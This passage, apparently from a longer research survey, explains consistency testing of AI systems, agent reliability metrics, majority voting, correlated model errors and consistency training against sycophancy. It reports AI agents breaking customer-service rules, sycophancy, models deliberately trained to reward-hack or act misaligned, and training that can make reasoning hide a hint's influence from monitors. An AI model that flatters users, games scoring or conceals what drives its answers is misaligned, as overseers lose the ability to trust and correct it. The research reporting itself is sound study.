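This method does not work for large neural networks, for two reasons. First, the calculation is too big. Fluri and colleagues note that verifying even a network's resistance to small changes in its input is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In a common type of network, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. A network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units, and two copies side by side have up to 2²⁰⁰. Language models are far larger than that. Second, a proof requires a formula for the relation between the inputs,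 and nobody has a formula for "these two questions mean the same". Testers therefore look for counterexamples. One is enough to show that a model is inconsistent, but failing to find any does not prove that the model is consistent.

### Models that people cannot grade

Fluri and colleagues made an early case for using such tests on models that exceed human ability, where people can't judge whether an answer is correct. They started with chess because programs already play it far better than any person. Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and no human can say whether a rating of 0.3 is right. But even a beginner can see that rotating the board leaves the position equally good if there are no pawns and castling is no longer possible. Similarly, if a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the rating.

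Rotating or reflecting the board changed Leela's rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 pawnless positions. For forced moves, the rate was 0.05% of 400,000 positions from a database of games. These rates are low, but some individual errors were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate for Black was 0%. Letting the program search eight times as many continuations reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

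For forecasting, the researchers wrote 380 questions about future events, with 1,220 variants, and put them to two models that were current in 2023. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. In the negation check, this means the probabilities of an event and its negation added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

| Check | What the rule requires | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
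|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event happens and that it doesn't add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecast sports records and running totals never move backwards over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

When the researchers asked exactly the same question four times, they found that randomness could account for less than 20% of the strong violations. They also told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and the result for Bayes' rule did not improve. This limited evidence suggests that a good score on one check need not carry over to another.

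The measured violation rate also depends on how testers choose their inputs. Fluri and colleagues trained a small language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, then reworded one fact in each of 500 cases. When they picked the fact at random, the model rarely changed its prediction, and only when it had been close to undecided. When they used the model's internals to pick the fact it weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. In chess, a program that bred new positions from the ones with the largest mismatches found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. A low violation rate on random inputs is therefore little evidence of how a system will handle inputs chosen to cause failures.

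### Measuring incoherence by arbitrage

The sizes of violations are hard to compare across rules, and even within one rule. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 45% chance of happening and a 45% chance of not happening, while another gives 1% and 89%. Both pairs add up to 90%, but the second is arguably worse because it implies that the event's chance is both 1% and 11%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures violations by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a bet on each party for 0.60, with each bet paying 1 if that party wins. The trader collects 1.20 and pays out at most 1, so it gains at least 0.20 whoever wins. Making a certain profit from mismatched prices is called arbitrage.

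The actual measure uses scores instead of bets. For each question, the forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The trader answers the same questions with coherent probabilities and gains the difference between the two scores. In the negation check, let a be the forecaster's probability that an event happens and b its probability that the event doesn't. The trader answers p and 1 − p. The trader's gain is

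2 ln p − ln a − ln(1 − b) if the event happens, and

2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a) − ln b if it doesn't.

Raising p increases the first gain and reduces the second, so the trader guarantees the most by choosing the p that makes them equal. The guaranteed gain is then

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The measure is zero exactly when a and b add up to 1. It is about 0.010 for the pair 45% and 45% and about 0.057 for 1% and 89%, so the second pair counts as nearly six times as inconsistent. The same method scores violations of any rule of probability in the same units.

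Paleka and colleagues also used a wider set of rules, which can detect a forecaster that answers 50% to everything. Such a forecaster passes the negation, paraphrasing and Bayes checks in the table above, but it fails the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B), because 50% × 50% is 25% and it answers 50% for P(A and B).

A test of whether arbitrage predicts accuracy used forecasters built from 2024 models and questions whose outcomes were already known. It compared the arbitrage each forecaster allowed with its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Forecasters that allowed less arbitrage tended to have better Brier scores, and the checks that involved conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best. Because the relationship is between whole forecasters, arbitrage can help rank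 them before the outcomes are known, but it can't show whether a particular forecast is right.

### Why identical inputs can get different outputs

The simplest test of consistency is to run the same input several times and compare the outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token, then usually picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. Developers can turn this sampling off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The output should then be the same every time, but in practice it often varies between runs.

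Rounding partly explains why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. A computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. If the order were always the same, rounding would not make the results vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order changes. A provider processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which the software adds numbers depends on the batch's size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

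"Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" describes a test in which an open model received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When the calculations were rewritten so that their order no longer depended on batch size (the number of requests processed together), all 1,000 answers were the same. Providers can therefore remove this kind of inconsistency, though the model then runs more slowly.

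### Repeated runs of AI agents

For agents, small differences can build up over many steps. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on every task, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it. The 165 tasks from GAIA require web browsing and work with files, while those from τ-bench simulate an airline's customer service. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

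Their main measure of consistency for a task is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. If half the runs succeed, 2p − 1 is 0 and so is the score. If 90% succeed, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. If none succeed, it is (−1)² = 1, so an agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent on it.

The formula comes from the variance. If an agent succeeds with probability p, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². According to the researchers' website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task whose five runs did not all have the same result, an error that four readers spotted.

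The corrected score requires someone to grade each run against a right answer, which a metamorphic test does not. It also counts only success and failure, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers scores 1. With only five runs, chance can also inflate the score. An agent with a true 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average, because its runs would often split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 by chance.

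Averaged over the two sets of tasks, the 15 agents scored between 0.55 and 0.87. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order. The type of task made a large difference. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 has a combined score for consistency of outcomes, actions and costs of 0.84 in customer service, but only 0.61 on GAIA.

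The least accurate agent on GAIA solved 12.9% of the tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, it tied for the highest outcome consistency score, 0.84, with three agents that solved between 68.5% and 79.2%. Much of its score follows from its low accuracy. The score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so an agent that succeeds in 12.9% of its runs must score at least (2 × 0.129 − 1)² ≈ 0.55, however its successes are spread over the tasks. An agent that succeeds in half its runs can score anything from 0 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues intended their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one is only partly independent.

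*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends reporting the number of tasks on which an agent succeeds every time, which avoids rewarding an agent that fails every time. If an agent has a 90% chance of success in each independent run, it will succeed in all five of five runs on only 59% of tasks.

The measure of sensitivity to rewording divides accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the original ones, and caps the result at 1. An agent therefore scores 1 even when rewording changes which tasks it gets right, provided the gains and losses cancel out, as they nearly did in Faghih and colleagues' tests.

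Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately. They had GPT-4o check the full record of each customer service task for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or failing to check a customer's identity. Each task with a violation gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, based on its worst violation. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those tasks.

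Two models with similar consistency can have very different safety scores. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports an outcome consistency of 0.76 in customer service, and its *GPT-5.2* page reports 0.80. But Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.70, so its safety score was 1 − 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.55. GPT-5.2 broke a rule in about 5% of tasks and scored 0.97.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, as with an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. But their separate safety score is also an average, and that agent would score 0.99 even if every catastrophe were given the highest severity. They therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so better consistency cannot offset any fall in the safety measures.

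## What agreement shows about correctness

A consistency test measures how often a system gives different answers to equivalent inputs, but people who rely on the system usually want to know how often it is wrong. The inconsistency rate sets a minimum for the error rate but not a useful maximum.

### The minimum error rate

Take many pairs of equivalent inputs, where the two inputs in each pair share a single right answer. Let D be the probability that the two outputs differ. When they differ, at least one of them is wrong, so a pair contains at least D wrong outputs on average. Each pair has two outputs, which gives

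average error rate ≥ D/2

If D is 0.12, then 12 of every 100 pairs differ, and at least 12 of the 200 outputs, or 6%, are wrong. An auditor could then reject a supplier's claim of 98% accuracy on the same inputs without knowing any of the right answers.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. If a system answers eight versions of a question and its most common answer appears five times, at most five answers can be right, so at least three are wrong.

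If D is 0, the minimum error rate is 0%, and the true rate can be anything from 0% to 100%. System 2, the benefit program with the wrong threshold, makes the same decision on files A and B and is wrong on both. When only two decisions are possible, even a little disagreement rules out a 100% error rate, because one of two different decisions must be right. A pay-or-refuse program with a D of 0.12 therefore has an error rate between 6% and 94%, a range too wide to help anyone decide whether to use it.

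The minimum doesn't apply where several answers are acceptable, as with the lawful awards of 50 and 60.

### Agreement as evidence

Agreement can make it more likely that an answer is right, but it doesn't prove it. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how much more likely for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using finance questions with known answers. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and made three versions for each kind of change. They then gave each set of answers a consistency score from 0 to 1.

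| Consistency score | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistency was a strong warning sign, since the odds of an error were about eight times higher in the inconsistent cases. But the consistent group was almost nine times as large, so it still contained 60% of all the errors. A firm that accepted only the consistent answers would have cut its error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. A stricter score would not have helped much, because in 77.7% of the consistent errors the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. (One of the ten changes reversed the meaning of the question, so that the right answer changed too. Repeating an answer was a mistake in those cases, and they say little about equivalent inputs.)

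Checking for agreement may miss a larger share of errors as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models of different sizes by asking each question many times. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but the number of errors that a model repeated every time stayed about the same or rose slightly.

### Majority voting

Developers also use agreement to choose an answer. In a method called self-consistency, they run a model several times on the same question with random sampling and take the most common final answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an early Google language model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, with 40 runs per problem.

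A vote over enough independent runs almost always returns the model's most likely answer. Voting therefore works if the right answer is the most likely one, even if the model gives it in only 30% of runs and the other 70% are spread over many different answers. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, voting lowers the chance of getting the right one. For example, if a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 40% of runs, the majority answer from 25 runs has only a 15% chance of being right, and that chance falls towards zero with more runs.

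In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small, older models answer each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Voting, which selects the most common answer, lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because the gains on the remaining questions were larger. Even on the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for the first model and 28.6% for the second.

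Stronger models already answer most questions correctly, so extra runs mostly repeat the first run's answer. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains from voting level off early in modern models and sometimes reverse.

### When agreement certifies an answer

Agreement is the share of runs, or of equivalent inputs, that produce the most common answer. This share would be the same whether that answer was right or wrong. Whether the most common answer is right depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives a condition under which it must be right.

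Let p be the share of right answers and b the share of the most common wrong answer. Suppose that no wrong answer makes up more than 1/L of all the wrong answers, where L is at least 1:

b ≤ (1 − p)/L

If the most common answer is wrong, its share is b, which is at most (1 − p)/L and therefore at most 1/L. So if agreement is above 1/L, the most common answer cannot be wrong.

In the following two cases the system is right equally often:

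| Right answers | Wrong answers | L | Agreement needed | Actual agreement | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20%, 20% and 20% on three different answers | 3 | above 33% | 40% | right |
| 40% | 60% on a single answer | 1 | above 100% | 60% | wrong |

Agreement of 40% is enough to certify the most common answer when the wrong answers are spread over three alternatives, but no level of agreement is enough when they all fall on one. The actual agreement is higher in the second case, so anyone who trusted the answer with more agreement would trust the wrong one.

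Many decision systems are always in the second position. A program that can only pay or refuse has one possible wrong answer in each case, so L is always 1. This method cannot certify the program's decisions as correct, even if they agree completely across reformatted files.

The threshold is difficult to use for two more reasons. First, L depends on which answers are wrong, so someone has to estimate it on cases with known answers and assume that the estimate holds for new ones. Second, a small number of runs exaggerates agreement, because chance helps decide which answer is most common. Khanbayov and Kurban give the example of a system whose four possible answers have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. Its true agreement is 50%, but the average measured agreement is 67% with two runs and 54% with eight.

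### The redrawn charts

To measure L, Khanbayov and Kurban needed inputs that were certain to be equivalent and questions with exact answers. They used charts, because a program can draw the same data in different ways and calculate the right answer from it. Their program drew each chart in eight styles, varying features such as colours, fonts and plotting software. They generated three separate datasets of 350 charts and tested three vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Two were versions of Qwen2.5-VL and the third was InternVL2-8B.

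Combining the answers to all eight drawings by voting raised accuracy by 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points compared with using one drawing. Asking eight times about a single drawing changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points. Agreement also indicated correctness, since the models were right in 86% to 92% of the cases where all eight answers matched.

However, agreement did not guarantee correctness. Among questions whose most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which corresponds to thresholds of 75% and 67%. A threshold based on the median would miss many of these errors, because half of the cases had an L at or below the median, and in 27% to 31% of cases L was exactly 1, meaning that all the wrong answers were the same.

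The result also depended on which features of the charts varied. Changing the plotting software caused more than twice as much disagreement as changing any other feature, and most features had no measurable effect. Khanbayov and Kurban discovered this partly through a bug that drew every chart in an earlier version of the experiment with the same plotting software. In that version, agreement predicted correctness less well than the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. After the bug was fixed, agreement did better for two models and about equally well for the third. Eight versions of an input are therefore of little use if they differ only in ways that don't affect the model.

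Khanbayov and Kurban then used agreement as a training target. They took the larger Qwen model's most common answer to each of 250 charts, treated it as correct, and trained the model to give that answer for every drawing of that chart. They did this five times, with different random seeds or datasets. The accuracy of the model's majority answer fell in all five runs, by 3.6 to 21.2 points on the types of chart used in training and by 10.4 to 27.2 points on two other types. On those other types, the model's agreement with itself rose in every run, while its accuracy on single drawings fell in every run. On the training types, accuracy on single drawings fell in three runs and rose by a point or less in two.

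The likely reason is that the training treated wrong majorities as correct. Before training, the model was right about only 20% to 32% of the scatter plots, depending on the dataset. In two of the three datasets, training reduced this to between 0% and 6%. Such training also lowers L by replacing a range of wrong answers with a single one, which removes the condition that made agreement useful.

These results come from computer-generated charts and open models released in 2024 and early 2025. The training experiment used only one model and one training method. Khanbayov and Kurban present it as a case where training on consensus fails, and they don't claim it always will.

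Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, reported the opposite result. They also trained a small model on its own consensus across altered inputs, and its average score on nine benchmarks rose from 43.8 to 50.3. The type of image can't be the whole explanation for the difference. Khanbayov and Kurban describe those benchmarks as natural images, but one of them consists of questions about charts, and the model's score on it rose from 74.2 to 76.7.

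Two other differences may matter more. Kaya and colleagues restored the original model before each new question, so a wrong consensus on one question could not damage the answers to others. Over 90% of the total gain came from three benchmarks on which the original model had scored below 10, while scores fell on three of the five where it had started above 68. Training on consensus may help a model that fails at a task for superficial reasons and do little for one that already performs well, but neither experiment tested this directly.

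### Repeated runs of agents

An agent's repeated runs on the same question can agree in their actions as well as their answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several texts, for a total of 8,000 runs. The models could search for a text, open it and submit an answer. Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions each model used on each question.

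| Model | Accuracy with 1–2 sequences | Accuracy with 4 or more | Difference, all questions | Difference, easy questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45.3 points | 16.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 32.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 17.6 points | 11.2 points |

All four models were much more accurate on questions they approached in the same way each time. Much of this difference comes from question difficulty, because hard questions tend to produce both more varied searches and more wrong answers. Mehta rated difficulty by how often the four models answered a question correctly. Among the easy questions, the difference shrank for every model and disappeared for Claude. When Mehta adjusted for difficulty across all 200 questions, a link between consistency and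 accuracy remained for the other three models, but it was weak for two of them.

Claude may have made too few errors on easy questions for a difference to show. The difficulty rating also includes each model's own results, so adjusting for it probably removes some of the real link between agreement and correctness as well as the confounding by difficulty.

Consistency was a poor guide to correctness on the hardest questions. In 61 cases, a model used only one or two sequences on a hard question, and an automatic text comparison marked 52 of the answers wrong. About 30% of those 52 were right but worded differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", so the model was wrong in roughly 60% of the 61 cases.

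A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2 points. Mehta attributes this to early mistakes, such as searching for the wrong person, that misdirect the rest of the run. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised Claude's accuracy more, from 81.5% to 87.8% of the questions it answered, but left 38% of the questions unanswered. As a share of all questions, Claude's wrong answers fell from 18.5% to about 7.5%, while its right answers fell from 81.5% to about 54%. This may well be an improvement if a person can deal with the unanswered questions.

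The same rule hardly helped Gemini. Its three runs agreed on 65% of the questions, the highest share of any model, but its accuracy on those questions was only 73.4%, compared with 72.2% for a single run.

### Asking different models

If one model keeps repeating a mistake, a different model might not make it. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested this by having models from different developers solve the same problems separately, then using their answers to choose among 12 solutions that one of the models had written for each problem. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, choosing the most common of the 12 answers gave 36.7% accuracy. Choosing the answer that most of the models supported gave 56.7%, the highest score possible with those 12 solutions.

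The improvement was much smaller in other subjects. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 35.9%, which could be due to chance. Liu also counted how often all the models gave the same wrong answer, since voting cannot reveal such an error. This happened on none of the competition problems and on 14.3% of the questions in a broad test of knowledge.

The spread of wrong answers helps explain these differences. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) examines mathematics problems on which a model's most common answer was wrong. In a general collection of problems, that answer made up 65% to 87% of the model's wrong answers, which corresponds to an L between about 1.1 and 1.5. In competition problems it made up 20% to 63%, for an L between about 1.6 and 5. On factual, common-sense and forecasting questions, none of the five voting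 methods tested gave a consistent improvement, even with 25 runs of each of five models. The paper concludes that agreement can't replace an independent check of the answers, but Liu's competition results suggest that it sometimes can, where wrong answers are scattered widely enough.

Models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The rate was higher for models from the same developer. It was also higher for pairs of more accurate models, even after accounting for shared developers.

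A second model can be useful because it often answers correctly, even though two models tend to agree when both are wrong. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which one model always gave the same wrong answer and found that a second, larger model repeated that error every time on only 9.6% of them. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results because Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model answered correctly, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong.

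Statisticians can express shared errors as a loss of independent opinions. If n judges are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models that judged other models' answers. The ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. For three models from different companies, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three forecasts were worth about 1.2 independent ones.

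### What makes errors shared

The usual explanation is that developers train their models on much of the same text, so a misconception that is widespread in that text can end up in all of them. This is plausible, but none of these studies isolated the effect of shared training data. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that it can't be the only cause. They showed models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models chose the same letter more often than chance would predict. Similar designs and training methods may therefore also play a part.

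A misleading input can cause the same error in otherwise different systems. If a clerk types a claimant's income as 530 instead of 350, every correctly written program will refuse the claim, and converting the file to another format will not fix the mistake. Exam questions can also mislead by offering a tempting wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and suggests that tempting options are often the reason. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote does not show which one.

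Systems also share errors when their builders follow the same faulty standard. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate less accurate models, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. Developers who trained several models to satisfy that judge would reward them all for repeating its mistakes. The same can happen without machine learning. If three teams separately wrote benefit programs from the specification that says 300 instead of 400, all three programs would refuse a claimant who earns 350.

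## What training for consistency changes

Developers can use consistency rules to train a model as well as to test it. To combine this with ordinary training on single answers, Pres and colleagues add a term that scores related answers together. In one version, training looks for the parameters θ (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) that make this sum as large as possible:

L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

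L measures how well the model does on ordinary training examples. The function φ takes two related prompts, x₁ and x₂, and the model's answers to them, y₁ and y₂. It equals 0 if the answers satisfy the consistency rule and −1 if they don't. E is the average over the answers the model might give, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. If λ is 2 and the model breaks the rule on 10% of pairs, the sum falls by 0.2.

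The first term, L, is needed to distinguish a useful model from one that answers "A" to every question or refuses to answer any, because such trivial models also get the best possible value of φ. Alternatively, developers could train a finished model for consistency and penalize it for drifting far from its starting point.

Critics could reply that the difficulty remains, because somebody must now specify the relations between answers instead of the answers themselves. Pres and colleagues respond that judging whether two answers fit together is easier than writing a good answer, and that language models can already do much of the judging. This is plausible for reworded questions but less so for advice about colleges or jobs, where people disagree about which details should matter. Pres and colleagues also accept that such training might make a model too rigid where context is relevant, and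 they don't ask for perfect consistency.

### Four ways to remove the effect of a hint

Much of the research on training for consistency concerns sycophancy, or flattery of the user. Suppose a user asks which planet is closest to the sun, (A) Mercury or (B) Venus. The clean prompt contains only the question, while the hinted prompt starts with "I believe the answer is B". A sycophantic model answers A to the clean prompt and B to the hinted one. Four methods train the model to treat the hinted prompt like the clean one, and they differ in what must match across the two prompts.

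Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains a model to produce the same output text for a hinted prompt as for a clean one. The model first answers the clean prompt, perhaps with a few sentences about orbits followed by "A". The developer then trains it to give that response to the hinted prompt, raising the probability of each token in turn. The developer doesn't need to know that A is right, because the model's own answer is the target. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* and tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They chose the option in each training hint at random so that the model would learn to ignore hints instead of contradicting them.

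Before consistency training, the model chose a particular wrong option 23 percentage points more often when the prompt pointed to it with the kind of hint used in the training data. After training, the difference was 3 points. For eight other misleading features, such as a wrongly answered example earlier in the prompt, the average difference fell from 43 points to 27. Part of the improvement did not come from training on hints, because a control model trained on its own answers to prompts without hints also improved, from 23 points to 16 and from 43 to 38.

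Activation consistency training (ACT) works on a model's activations, the numbers each of its layers computes for every token. The developer records the original model's activations on the clean prompt, then trains the model to produce similar ones on the hinted prompt by reducing the average squared distance between the two sets. The comparison covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, which here is the question and its options. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), after a preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small model. When they copied the clean activations into the model while it processed a hinted prompt, it resisted the hint 86% of the time, up from 49%.

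Attention consistency training (AttCT), introduced in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), matches a different internal quantity, the model's attention weights. Each layer contains attention heads, which use weights that add up to 1 to control how much information a token receives from each token before it. When a hint is present, some heads give weight to the "B" in it. AttCT trains the model so that the weights for each token of the question are similar on both prompts. It compares the weights using a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

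Rate matching consistency training (RMCT) compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, give the example of a model that chooses the suggested option in 40% of its attempts at the hinted prompt and 5% of its attempts at the clean one. Each attempt at the hinted prompt earns the reward

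−(p − q)(T − p)

where p is 0.40, q is 0.05, and T is 1 if the attempt answered B and 0 otherwise. An attempt that answered B gets −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other attempt gets −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes the second kind more common, and the rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge.

Training a model to match the whole text of a BCT target could teach it to leave a hint out of its reasoning and still follow it, a side effect that RMCT was meant to avoid. The target comes from a prompt with no hint, so it never mentions one, and training penalizes reasoning such as "the user thinks it is B". Anyone who reads the model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour would then miss the hint's influence. Imran and colleagues measured what share of the answers changed by a hint mentioned it. After BCT, the share fell substantially in both models they tested. After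 RMCT, it did not fall significantly for any kind of hint outside the training data, though in one model it did fall for the kind in the training data. RMCT needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it used 256 attempts at each.

BCT's targets also stay fixed while the model changes. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) instead trained the model on answers it generated to the hinted prompt during training. A frozen copy of the original model, which received only the clean prompt, scored each token. Across three models, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for training on fixed targets. Fixed targets also reduced general ability in some cases, once by 28 points on a mathematics test, and the new method largely avoided this.

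### Results for ordinary models

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025. They measured how often the model avoided giving a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and how accurate it was when the user suggested nothing.

| Training | Avoided the suggested wrong answer | Accuracy without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% |
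| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Preference training | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Fixed answers from an older model | 81.4% | 66.4% |

Gemini had little room to improve. BCT removed just under a quarter of its sycophantic answers, while ACT's gain was within the margin of error. Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, avoided the suggested answer 62.1% of the time before training, 74.0% after BCT and 73.3% after ACT.

The other two rows show that the results depend on how the model is trained. Preference training, which rewarded the model for preferring its clean answer to its hinted one, made Gemini more sycophantic. In the last row, the target answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and accuracy fell by 24 points. Irpan and colleagues take this as evidence that a model should train on its own current answers.

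BCT and ACT also made models better at refusing disguised harmful requests. BCT had the larger effect on Gemini, but it also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

### Models with known faults

Gemini usually answered correctly when there was no hint. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, asked what happens when a model has a serious fault before consistency training begins. They took seven open models and deliberately trained faults into them, producing 108 faulty models with one of four faults:

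- Emergent misalignment: after training on risky financial advice, the model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
- Reward hacking: the model exploits loopholes in the way a task is scored.
- Spurious correlation: the model rates restaurant reviews as positive because they mention the ambience.
- Sycophancy: the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. It learned this from about 20 examples in which the user's answer was right.

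Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency training methods, including ACT and BCT. In the other five, the model wrote its own training answers, for example by making three attempts and keeping the most probable one, keeping only answers that agreed across formats, or revising a first draft.

| Fault | Runs in which it decreased, all seven methods | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
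|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 71.9% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Reward hacking | 63.4% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Spurious correlation | 49.7% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 24.7% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

The other five methods had smaller effects. On average they reduced reward hacking by 9.1 points and raised sycophancy by 4.2.

The large reductions under ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models, since a model that can no longer do a task well may also be unable to cheat at it. On a general knowledge test with four options per question, models trained with ACT averaged 28% and those trained with BCT 26%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%.

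The effects also depended on the starting model. Under the five other methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, whereas it had usually fallen in smaller models. Ten runs are few, but they are a reason not to assume that results from small models hold for large ones.

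### Why some faults grew and others shrank

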